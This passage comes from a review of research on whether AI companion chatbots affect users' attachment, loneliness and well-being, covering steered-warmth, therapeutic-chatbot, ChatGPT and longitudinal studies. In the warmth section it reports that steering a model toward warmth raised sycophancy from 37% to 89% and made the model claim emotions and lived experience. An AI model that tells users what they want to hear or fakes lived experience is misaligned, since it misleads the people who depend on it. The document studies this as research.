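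Each of these experiments used only one kind of companion, so they can't show how much its warmth contributes to a bond. Kirk and colleagues varied the warmth. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked for four weeks with a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. This trial is the most informative of the experiments on how a bond with an AI develops.

The usual way to change a chatbot's manner is to give it written instructions, but users can override them. Kirk and colleagues tested this with simulated users, who told a chatbot with such instructions to act more like a friend or a tool. Its manner shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. They needed the cold group's chatbot to stay cold for a month, so they changed the model's internal workings instead.

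A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in many layers before choosing the next word. The researchers looked for a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that would make the model warmer when added to its activations. They assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant reply to the same message. A training procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

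The researchers added the vector at one of the middle layers of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They controlled the strength with a multiplier, λ:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with the model behaving as usual at 0. If a participant mentioned sleeping badly, a model at −1 might list common causes of insomnia, while a model at 1 might tell her how much it cares and describe a bad night of its own. The researchers counted simulated emotions, humor and claims of lived experience as relationship-seeking.

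A separate study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and remained coherent. Scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning also stayed within 5% of normal. But sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, settings slightly more extreme than any in the trial. The warm chatbots were therefore probably more agreeable too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreeableness. For someone like Dana, a chatbot's affection may have quite different effects from its agreement that her boyfriend is neglecting her.

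Participants talked to their assigned chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the five levels of warmth and to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About 400 people used a chatbot at each level of warmth, and 91% of those who started were still taking part at the end.

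### What warmth did in a month

The main comparison is between people who had a warm chatbot (λ above 0) and those who had a cold one (λ below 0). All outcomes below use scales from 0 to 100. The differences are averages over the month, except the last, which comes from the end of the study.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
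| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal things | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People liked the warm chatbots more and became more attached to them, but didn't find them more useful. Liking, separation distress and plans for future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting, around 0.5, and fell at 1, the warmest. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley," the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. They also rated 100 existing models, and the typical one from 2025 was at about 0.3 on the same scale.

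People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, but only about 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed because people got somewhat bored with the warm ones and came to like the cold ones more than they had at first. Someone who chose between the two after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much more they would enjoy the warm one a month later.

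Separation distress, by contrast, rose. The researchers measured it each Friday with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. It rose faster with warm chatbots than with cold ones, but the difference was less than a point a week, so most of the increase also occurred among people with cold chatbots. Most of the increase came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so "growing attachment" suggests a steadier climb than the data show.

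Meanwhile, people's sense of being connected and understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week. It fell somewhat faster with the warm chatbots, though they still scored well above the others. Memory of past conversations did not affect how much people liked the chatbot. Even without memory, the warm chatbots gave people a stronger impression that the AI knew them.

### The choice to say goodbye

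People may not describe their feelings accurately, so Kirk and colleagues also observed participants' behavior. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could have one last conversation to say goodbye or leave immediately. They received a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay.

About 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. They were much sadder about the conversations ending than those who left (66 against 36 out of 100), which suggests that the choice partly reflects attachment. Participants were most likely to say goodbye to moderately warm chatbots.

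However, people also said goodbye surprisingly often to the coldest chatbot, so farewell rates did not differ significantly between warm and cold chatbots overall. Politeness or curiosity might explain some of these farewells. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings, so a cold reply to a farewell can evidently hurt.

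### No benefit to well-being

If the bond were good for people, their well-being should have improved over the month. Participants completed questionnaires before and after the trial on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and contact with friends and family. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05), so even a small benefit or harm from warmth is unlikely on average. For social health, it was 0.04 standard deviations (plausible range −0.02 to 0.10).

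People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one (2.5 points), but this advantage shrank over the month. Like Li's students, they felt better without a lasting change.

The trial also bears on Guingrich and Graziano's idea that chatbots affect people's social lives because people see them as humanlike. A month with a warm chatbot made AI seem considerably more conscious to people (11 points) and shifted their view of the chatbot from a tool toward a friend (14 points). If humanlikeness strongly affected relationships, social health should have changed at least a little too. The warm chatbots also expressed emotions and talked about themselves, which gave users some opportunity to show care in return. This did not detectably reduce isolation, which is some evidence against Li's suggestion, though neither the questionnaires nor the trial focused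 on looking after someone.

The topic of conversation mattered more than the warmth. People who discussed emotional and personal topics came to rely on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened during the month. Yet their emotional health was only 0.06 standard deviations worse than the politics group's at the end. It isn't clear that emotional conversations did harm, because the politics group may have benefited from its debates.

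### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction, especially by Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, distinguishes "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. People usually want what they like, but this research suggests that one can change without the other. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less every year yet crave them as much as ever.

Kirk and colleagues argue that warm AI produced a mild version of this split. To see how many people it affected, they estimated each person's trend in liking, from daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and in wanting, from weekly ratings of separation distress. Combining the two trends gives four profiles.

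| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |

The researchers call the last profile a sign of dependency formation. To express how much warm AI contributed to it, they borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected than would have been otherwise:

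number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more had the profile, a gap of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this gap implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot had the profile, compared with about 21% of those with a cold one. The result is narrowly statistically significant. If warmth made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time.

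The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. The same calculation gives harm rates of about 27% and 18%, respectively. This comparison comes closest to real AI companionship, and the evidence for it is considerably stronger.

However, "harm" is a strong word for what these people experienced. About 18% of those who spent a month debating policy with a distant chatbot also had the dependency profile, and it is hard to see them as hooked. The profile depends on the direction of each trend, not its size, so someone whose liking slipped from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 20 to 22 would fall into the same group as someone who came to dread every weekend. The researchers checked how the size of the trends affected the result, but the main figures include everyone with the profile,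 however small their changes. The trend in wanting also relies on only four ratings per person, the last taken just as the study ended.

For every 11 people who talk about their feelings with a warm AI, one additional person will enjoy it less but be sadder to stop. This is a warning sign for emotional dependence, which also requires that use be hard to control or harmful. The trial found no harm to average well-being, although a few people could still have done badly.

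### What the single session adds

Most of these comparisons are between people who all talked to an AI for a month, so they don't show what a month of AI use does compared with hardly any. To test this, Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people had one session of 30 to 40 minutes with a chatbot at one of the same five levels of warmth, then completed another survey about a month later.

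In this second study, the researchers did assign warmth at random, so its results on warmth are solid. A single session with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect a month later on people's emotional or social health or on their plans to seek AI companionship. In the month-long trial, warmth did increase those plans. Repeated use therefore seems to matter, and a fifteen-minute experiment may miss its effect.

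Comparing the two studies directly is riskier because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other. Both samples came from the same pool, but people who sign up for a conversation every weekday for a month may have more free time or be more curious about AI than people who sign up for one session. These differences could affect how attached they get.

This weakens the finding that people were more likely to say goodbye after a month than after one session. The odds were about twice as high, so if 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did after one session. That suggests a good part of the farewells after a month were ordinary politeness, which doesn't take a month to develop.

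The same caution applies to well-being. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed politics for a month had somewhat better emotional health (0.09 standard deviations), while those who discussed their feelings were no better or worse off. Kirk and colleagues think emotional conversations might therefore be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That's plausible, but the emotional health of people who signed up for a month may already have been changing differently. The single-session group could also use ChatGPT as much as they liked, so the comparison isn't with people who had no AI.

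### Anxious attachment or an ordinary habit?

The split between liking and wanting may sound like anxious attachment. An anxious person can be desperate to hear from a partner who doesn't make them happy, and people in the trial became sadder about losing the chatbot even as they felt less and less understood by it.

But in attachment theory, this kind of anxiety comes from inconsistent care, and the chatbot answered every time. The trial also did not measure core features of anxious attachment, such as participants' fear that the AI would reject them or their need for reassurance that it cared. Yang and Oshio's questionnaire, which covers whether people want more affection from AI, would have been a better test. Sadness at an ending is not specific to anxious people, since secure people also miss those they are close to.

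Habit explains more of the results. People who do something every weekday for a month may miss it when it stops, even if they had become a bit bored. That would explain why sadness also rose among people with cold chatbots, and why it rose most in the final week. It doesn't explain why people were sadder to stop using warm chatbots than cold ones, so some of the sadness must come from the chatbot's manner.

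If people had developed either anxious attachment or a strong habit, one would also expect them to keep using the chatbot after the study. Kirk and colleagues measured only whether people intended to seek AI companionship in future. In the trials that checked whether people continued, most Replika users and nearly all Sam users stopped. Those trials were shorter and used different chatbots, but they suggest that this kind of wanting is usually weak. The most likely explanation is that most people developed a mild fondness for a daily routine, and that warmth made that fondness somewhat stronger.

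A minority may still have reacted as Dana would. If the sadness is a form of anxious attachment, it should grow fastest in people who were already anxious about their partners and friends, whereas if it is a habit, attachment style should make little difference. Testing this would require giving participants the ECR before they started using the chatbot, which Kirk and colleagues did not do.

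## Trials that recorded participants' attachment style

Two large trials asked people about attachment before they started using a chatbot. In one, insecurely attached students in Israel got more relief from anxiety than securely attached students did. In the other, which MIT and OpenAI ran, people who scored higher on an attachment questionnaire were lonelier after a month of using ChatGPT. Both results could be true of the same person, who might become less anxious but also be lonelier.

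Both teams treated attachment style as a moderator, meaning a trait measured at the start that changes how strongly a treatment works. Finding that a chatbot helps insecure people more than others would not show that it changes their attachment style.

### Three months with a therapeutic chatbot

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, recruited 977 university students in Israel who showed signs of anxiety or depression on a short screening questionnaire and were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 329 to use a chatbot called Kai for 12 weeks, 324 to attend group therapy, and 324 to a waiting list.

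Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It sends encouragement in the morning, prompts users to look back on their day in the evening, and offers breathing exercises and techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. Users can also talk to it at any hour, and it remembers earlier conversations. On average, students used it three days a week for a total of 82 minutes, and 61% were still active in the last week. The therapy groups had about 20 members each and met a clinical psychologist for 90 minutes a week.

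Anxiety in the results below means general nervousness and worry, not fear of abandonment. Each cell gives the average scores at the start, after 12 weeks and three months later.

| Outcome | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms (0–21) | 7.2, 6.3, 6.2 | 7.5, 8.7, 8.5 | 7.5, 8.7, 8.8 |
| Depression (0–27) | 7.6, 6.7, 6.5 | 8.2, 7.9, 8.0 | 7.9, 8.9, 8.8 |
| Well-being (0–100) | 54.9, 61.4, 61.0 | 52.4, 53.1, 53.0 | 53.0, 50.4, 49.3 |

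After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored about 2.1 points lower on anxiety symptoms than either of the other groups, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Among students who started at 10 or above, a common clinical cutoff, 57% of Kai's users had dropped below it, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list. Kai's users also did better than the waiting list on depression and better than both groups on well-being. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell by similar amounts in all three groups.

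### How much more did insecure students gain?

Students filled in a short version of the ECR before the trial. Shoshani and colleagues then compared Kai's effect on those who scored high and low on each trait.

| Trait at the start | Effect on anxiety symptoms if high | Effect if low |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| Attachment avoidance | 2.41 | 1.99 |
| Loneliness | 2.92 | 1.14 |

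The researchers call these numbers reductions, which makes it sound as if anxious students' symptoms fell by 2.6 points. That can't be right, because Kai's users improved by only 0.9 points on average. The two figures for attachment anxiety do average out to almost exactly 2.08, which is Kai's advantage over the waiting list. So they almost certainly measure how much better off students were with Kai than without it. If "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average, as they usually do in this kind of analysis, the result amounts to this:

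Kai's advantage = 2.08 + 0.52 × (standard deviations above average in attachment anxiety)

A student like Dana, whose attachment anxiety is one standard deviation above average, would score about 2.6 points better than if she had stayed on the waiting list. A student of average attachment anxiety would score 2.1 points better, so most of the benefit does not depend on attachment style. The benefit differs between high and low scorers by about one point on a 21-point scale, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

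The result for avoidance is less certain. The researchers report an effect of 1.99 for students low in avoidance, but the middle of the plausible range they give, 1.26 to 2.26, is 1.76. If 1.99 is an error, the gap is about 0.65 points rather than 0.42. Either way, the evidence for the gap is weak (p = 0.04) and would not have met the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers used for their main outcomes, which the result for attachment anxiety (p = 0.004) would have met.

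Attachment style made no significant difference to Kai's effect on depression, well-being, life satisfaction or post-traumatic stress. The researchers had predicted the two significant results, so they probably didn't pick them out afterwards from the ten combinations of trait and outcome. In the protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), they wrote that people high in attachment anxiety or avoidance would benefit more, particularly in anxiety symptoms. The protocol is dated about a month after data collection began, but well before anyone had finished the 12 weeks.

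The result is still hard to attribute to attachment in particular. Loneliness made a bigger difference than either attachment score, and the researchers tested each trait in a separate model. Anxiously attached students may have gained more partly because more of them were lonely.

An advantage over a waiting list can also arise in two ways. Students like Dana may have improved more with Kai than secure students did, or they may have got worse faster on the waiting list and Kai may have prevented that. Both would be real benefits, but the second is protection during a bad few months, which a person less exposed to stress might not need.

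### Did more messages cause more improvement?

Shoshani and colleagues suggest that insecure students gained more because they used Kai more. They combined loneliness, low social support and the two attachment scores into a measure of vulnerability. In their analysis, more vulnerable students sent more messages, and students who sent more messages had a larger fall in anxiety symptoms.

On average, participants one standard deviation more vulnerable than the mean sent 0.41 standard deviations more messages, and those who sent one standard deviation more messages had a 0.44 larger fall in symptoms. The indirect link between vulnerability and improvement, through messages, was therefore 0.18 (0.41 × 0.44), and the remaining direct link was 0.02. The researchers call this full mediation because messages accounted for nearly all of the connection. In a related analysis, every 100 extra messages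 were associated with roughly one point less anxiety at the end.

The trial can't establish that insecure students improved because they wrote more messages, since the researchers randomly assigned students to Kai, not to a number of messages. A student who found Kai useful in the second week probably kept writing, and one who found it useless probably stopped, in which case improvement caused the messages. The message count also covers the same 12 weeks as the improvement, so it can't show which came first. Students with more time, or more determination to get better, might both write more and recover faster without one causing the other.

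The path also starts from the combined measure, so it can't show that attachment contributed to the effect. Shoshani and colleagues ran the analysis after seeing the data and advise caution about it.

Lonely students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, twice as long as those who were not lonely (61 minutes). Shoshani and colleagues see this heavier use as how Kai helps, but it is also what we would expect if constant availability were feeding a growing habit. Use fell over the 12 weeks, which is some evidence against students becoming dependent. But 76% of Kai's users wanted to keep using it after the trial, and nobody has reported how many would have found it hard to stop.

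### How far to trust the result

Kai's users improved by 0.9 points on anxiety symptoms, while those on the waiting list deteriorated by 1.2, so more than half of Kai's advantage comes from the waiting-list group getting worse. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because Kai's users would probably have deteriorated too if they had been on the waiting list, but it does mean the size of the effect depends on the circumstances. Shoshani told HCPLive, in *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, that the trial took place during a long period of stress and uncertainty in Israel. In calmer times, the gap might have been a good deal smaller.

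Students in the therapy groups attended 10 of 12 sessions on average and 91% said the sessions helped, yet their anxiety symptoms rose as much as those of students on the waiting list. One possible reason is that the groups had 20 people, which is a lot for group therapy. Because this therapy worked no better than a waiting list, outperforming it is weak evidence that Kai is better than good therapy. The trial also didn't test Kai against one-on-one therapy, so it doesn't show how the two would compare for someone like Dana.

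All 977 students appear in the 12-week results, although 39% of Kai's users had stopped using it by then. Academic credit for taking part may explain why so few were lost from the study. Only 64% completed the follow-up three months later. The losses were almost identical across the groups, which is reassuring, but the reasons for staying may have differed. The researchers had promised students on the waiting list access to Kai or group therapy after the final survey, which gave those who still felt bad a reason to stay that unhappy Kai users didn't have. Shoshani and colleagues don't mention whether Kai's users kept using it after the 12 weeks, so it's unclear whether any gains at the follow-up were lasting or came from continued use.

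HCPLive identifies Shoshani as the chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), lists the investigators as its funders. An assistant with no tie to the company randomly assigned the students, and the analysts did not know which group was which. These precautions are sensible, but they can't prevent bias in what the students reported, since students knew whether they had Kai and rated their own symptoms. A replication by people with no stake in the product would be more useful than further analysis of this trial.

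*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), published earlier by Shoshani's team, appears to report the same trial. It covers 995 students instead of 977 and has nearly the same results, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Kai is quite unlike Replika, although the protocol calls it an AI companion. It is designed to reduce distress and gives users exercises to practice elsewhere. Software flags messages that may signal a crisis, and licensed clinicians review them and can contact the user. Kai's prompts also encourage users to notice the people in their lives. Its help resembles the kind that Arriaga and colleagues would expect to make an insecure person more secure, because it gives them things they can succeed at. A commercial companion that mainly offers affection shares Kai's constant availability but not much else, and the trial can't show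 which of Kai's features produced its results.

### A month with ChatGPT

The MIT and OpenAI trial used an ordinary chatbot and people who weren't selected for distress. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics, or anything they liked). All nine resulting groups used ChatGPT.

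In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported small differences between the groups. For instance, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on well-being.

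In both versions, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. In the first version, heavier users were lonelier at the end, socialized less and reported more problematic use, but the strongest link was with emotional dependence (a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the others). The researchers adjusted for people's initial scores, so these links don't only reflect lonely people staying lonely.

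Still, people chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship was falling apart in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier, with neither causing the other. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. A few extra minutes a day seem unlikely to have done much damage in a month, and were more likely a sign of something else.

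Fang and colleagues also gave participants the Adult Attachment Scale at the start. In an exploratory analysis in the first version of the paper, people with higher scores were lonelier in the fourth week (coefficient 0.11). The abstract of the revised version doesn't mention attachment.

The score is hard to interpret because the researchers describe high scorers as having "stronger emotional attachment tendencies," which is not the same as being insecure. A person who is comfortable depending on friends and a person who fears their friends will leave might both seem to have strong attachment tendencies, but they are near opposites in attachment theory. So the result can't show whether someone like Dana or someone like Owen had the lonelier month.

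The trial also had no group that used no AI, so it can't show that ChatGPT played any part in participants' loneliness. Anxiously attached people are probably lonelier than others in most months.

The first version also reports that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. Wang and colleagues found that anxiously attached young adults trust ChatGPT's accuracy more than others do, so trust could be one route from attachment anxiety to dependence. Nobody has tested both links in the same group of people.

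### Why the trials seem to disagree

| | Kai trial | ChatGPT trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Distressed students, average age 23 | Adults, average age 40 |
| Length | 12 weeks and a follow-up | 4 weeks |
| Average use | 82 minutes a week | 37 minutes a week |
| Comparison | Group therapy and a waiting list | Other versions of ChatGPT |
| Main outcomes | Symptoms, life satisfaction and well-being | Loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use |
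| People who used it more | Improved more | Did worse |
| People with higher attachment scores | Gained more in anxiety symptoms | Were lonelier at the end |

The difference in comparison groups best explains why the trials' results differ. Shoshani and colleagues compared having a chatbot with not having one, while Fang and colleagues compared nine versions of ChatGPT only with each other. If all nine versions helped or harmed participants equally, the second trial would find no difference between conditions. Its lack of an effect is therefore not evidence against the effect in the Kai trial.

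The attachment results are also compatible, because the trials made different comparisons. Suppose Dana, who is insecurely attached, would score 12 for anxiety symptoms without a chatbot and 9 with one, while a securely attached student would score 7 without and 5 with. Dana gains more, three points against two, but still ends up with worse symptoms. The Kai trial can detect her larger gain. A trial in which everyone has a chatbot can detect only that she ends up worse off than the secure student, and it would find this even if the chatbot helped her a great deal.

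The differences in participants and in products both give reason to expect more improvement in the Kai trial than in the ChatGPT trial. Distressed students have a lot of room to improve, and Kai's makers designed it to help them. Participants in the ChatGPT trial were only moderately lonely at the start, and those who discussed impersonal topics talked about things like how historical events shaped modern technology. One wouldn't expect such conversations to help or harm them much.

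The opposite results for heavy use are more puzzling because they concern the same behavior. This may be because people had different reasons to continue. Students who had signed up for emotional support would continue with Kai if it was working, while adults who had already done their five minutes might continue with ChatGPT because they had nobody else to talk to that evening. If so, we can't tell from either result what would happen if Dana wrote twice as much.

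But the trials measured different outcomes. Shoshani and colleagues measured how students felt, while Fang and colleagues also measured whether people saw others less and needed the chatbot more. A more worrying possibility is that an app could lower someone's anxiety while raising their dependence, and each trial would detect only one of these effects. The Kai trial's registration does list one relevant outcome, whether students intended to seek help from others, and the researchers predicted that Kai's users would be less inclined to seek traditional therapy. The paper on attachment doesn't report the result.

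*No person is an island* provides some evidence that attachment anxiety can amplify both the good and bad effects of working with AI. It reports four studies, including a field experiment, of 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia. The researchers predicted that employees who worked with AI more would feel a greater need for company, which would make them more helpful to coworkers, and also more loneliness, which would lead to insomnia and drinking after work. They expected these effects to be stronger in anxiously attached employees. The results generally supported these predictions. Because the participants were using AI to do their jobs, part of the loneliness may have come from having fewer colleagues to talk to, which a companion app wouldn't cause.

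### Did anyone measure attachment again?

The Kai trial may have collected evidence on whether AI companionship reinforces insecure attachment, but none has been published. The protocol lists a short ECR among the questionnaires to give students at the start and again after three months. The public registration doesn't include attachment among the trial's outcomes, and Shoshani and colleagues report only the initial scores. Either students never filled in the questionnaire a second time or their answers haven't been published. The paper also doesn't report whether loneliness or perceived social support changed, although both were on the same list.

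If the second set of scores exists, it would be informative. Whether a trial can detect a change in attachment style depends on how many people it has and how much scores wander by themselves:

smallest difference likely to show up ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(2 × (1 − r)) × √(2 ÷ n)

SD is the spread of scores, r is the correlation between a person's first and second scores, and n is the number of people in each group. The factor of 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a difference of the calculated size. With an SD of 1, a correlation of 0.7 over three months and 324 people per group, that difference is about 0.17 points on the ECR's 7-point scale. The new parents in Arriaga and colleagues' study became about 0.3 points less anxious in two years, so the Kai trial could detect a change of roughly half that size in three months. It would probably miss a slow effect that becomes important only after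 a year or two.

Even if Kai's users gave clearly more secure answers after 12 weeks, that might only be because they were in a better mood than the other groups. Keefer's experiments showed that a few minutes of unpleasant writing can shift attachment scores. A difference that persisted at the follow-up, among students who had stopped using Kai, would be much more convincing.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) probably uses data from the ChatGPT trial, since one of its four studies has the same design and number of participants. But the paper is about whether people prefer emotional support from AI or from humans, and that preference can shift without any change in attachment style.

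Only one study clearly gave participants an attachment questionnaire before and after a period of AI use, and it is small and unfinished. In Sag and Irias's *Companionship Without Commitment*, a research poster from Florida State University, undergraduates completed questionnaires on attachment, loneliness and depression. For 21 days they recorded how much time they spent with people close to them and with an AI chatbot, and they repeated the questionnaires on day 22. Sag and Irias don't report whether attachment changed. They do report that attachment anxiety didn't predict how much students used AI, but the figures for this contain an error, because a correlation of 0.203 is listed as much less significant than a smaller correlation beside it.

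Their analyses of loneliness and depression included only 26 students and no comparison group, so even a large change could have come from exams. Even if half of the students had been in a comparison group, the smallest detectable difference would have been about 0.85 points by the formula above, several times larger than any effect one could reasonably expect in three weeks.

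## Studies that followed users for months

Attachment style changes slowly, and most of the experiments on chatbots lasted a month or less. Over a longer period, a companion could keep insecure users insecure in two ways. They might withdraw from other people, leaving nobody to prove their fears wrong, or they might see people as often as before but expect more from them. Researchers have now followed chatbot users for up to a year, and they have learned much more about withdrawal than about expectations. They did not measure attachment style, so the evidence on insecurity is indirect.

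### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, 979 completed all four and 466 completed three, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The other 704 completed only one or two, so they provide little information about change.

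Each survey covered the previous four months. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations or looking for companionship. They also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people, and completed a broader measure of social connection. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in any one survey. The average frequency did not change significantly over the year, so it showed no sign that constant availability makes people return more and more often.

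| Measure | Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No |

So lonely people seem to turn to chatbots, whichever measure one uses. The evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier depends on one question.

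The mismatch has several possible explanations. Answers to a single question vary more with mood, so the result could be a fluke. The broader measure is more stable, and if a score barely moves in four months, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. Chatbot use may also make people feel more isolated without causing them to lose any friends. That would fit the idea of changed expectations quite well, but one question is weak evidence for it. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

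### Telling a change from a difference

A person who is lonely this year will probably be lonely next year too, and may use chatbots a lot in both years. Researchers traditionally account for this by comparing people who had the same loneliness score at the start. This works imperfectly, because people with the same score may differ in how lonely they usually are if one answered on a good day and another on a bad one.

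Suppose Dana and Owen rate their isolation from 1 to 7 in two surveys.

| | Usual isolation | First survey | Second survey | Usual chats per week | Chats per week at first survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Owen | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A long-term study can make a chatbot look harmful when it has no effect, because people's first survey answers may not reflect how isolated they usually are. Suppose Dana is usually two points more isolated than Owen, but they score the same on the first survey because she is having a good month and he has just heard about layoffs. Four months later, both are back to normal, so Dana scores two points higher. If she also used the chatbot six times as much, a traditional model would link her apparent increase in isolation to the chatbot. *Within-person reciprocal associations among physical activity, loneliness, and social anxiety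 in adolescence* makes this criticism of most long-term research in its own field.

The newer approach has an unwieldy name, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* applies it to teenagers who meet people they know from the internet, but the logic is the same for chatbots. The model estimates each person's usual level from their answers over time and then uses only the departures from that level to predict what happens next:

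next isolation − usual isolation = a × (isolation now − usual isolation) + b × (use now − usual use)

Here a is how much of a bad spell carries over to the next survey, and b is the effect of interest. In the table, neither Dana nor Owen used the chatbot more than usual, so their answers contain no information about b.

Suppose Dana feels as isolated as usual one spring but talks to the app nine times a week instead of six. If b is 0.1, her expected isolation in the next survey is 5 + 0.1 × 3, or 5.3. In effect, she is her own comparison group. Folk and Dunn describe increases that predict later increases, which is the kind of effect b measures.

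This removes stable differences between people, including their usual attachment anxiety, but not things that change during the study. If Dana's best friend moves abroad in March, she may talk to the app more that spring and feel more isolated by summer, and her isolation would appear in the model as an effect of the app. Folk and Dunn asked about some major events, such as moving house, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. Breakups tended to lower people's social connection four months later but weren't associated with more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results. A friend's departure or a slow falling-out still could.

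The timing of surveys can also hide effects. If a conversation calms Dana for an evening and makes her lonelier the next day, both effects are over long before the next survey. An effect that takes three years to build up would be just as hard to see. The model also needs at least three surveys to separate a person's usual level from temporary changes, and most studies of AI companions have fewer.

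### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who ran the large survey of Character.AI users, also followed users over time in *Living with AI Companions*, but with only two surveys. They questioned 1,182 people, then 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app.

People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start of the study were more likely to use it for companionship a year later (a coefficient of 0.32) and disclosed more to it (0.28), after adjusting for how much they had initially done each. Among the 331 who were still using it, the number who described their relationship with a chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This supports Shi and colleagues' suggestion that people can drift into emotional use of AI without looking for it.

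Heavy users were also more likely to continue. The odds of still using the app nearly doubled with each standard deviation of intensity, but using it mainly for companionship made no difference (odds ratio 1.03). The intensity scale partly measures feelings, though, with items such as whether people would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available.

People who kept up heavy use reported slightly lower well-being. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start would be expected to score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later than someone with average use who had been equally happy at the start. About half of that difference is a direct link that was not statistically significant.

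Zhang and colleagues argue that heavy users do worse mainly because they spend less time with people. Those who used the app more intensively did report less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02 between heavier use and well-being through time with others.

The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so the study can't distinguish people who gave up their friends for Character.AI from people who like it and have always seen few others. On the central question of withdrawal, this year-long study is therefore no better than a single survey. When the researchers assumed that use during the year had been closer to its starting level, the link between use and well-being weakened. This suggests that the link is mostly between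 use and well-being at the same point in time.

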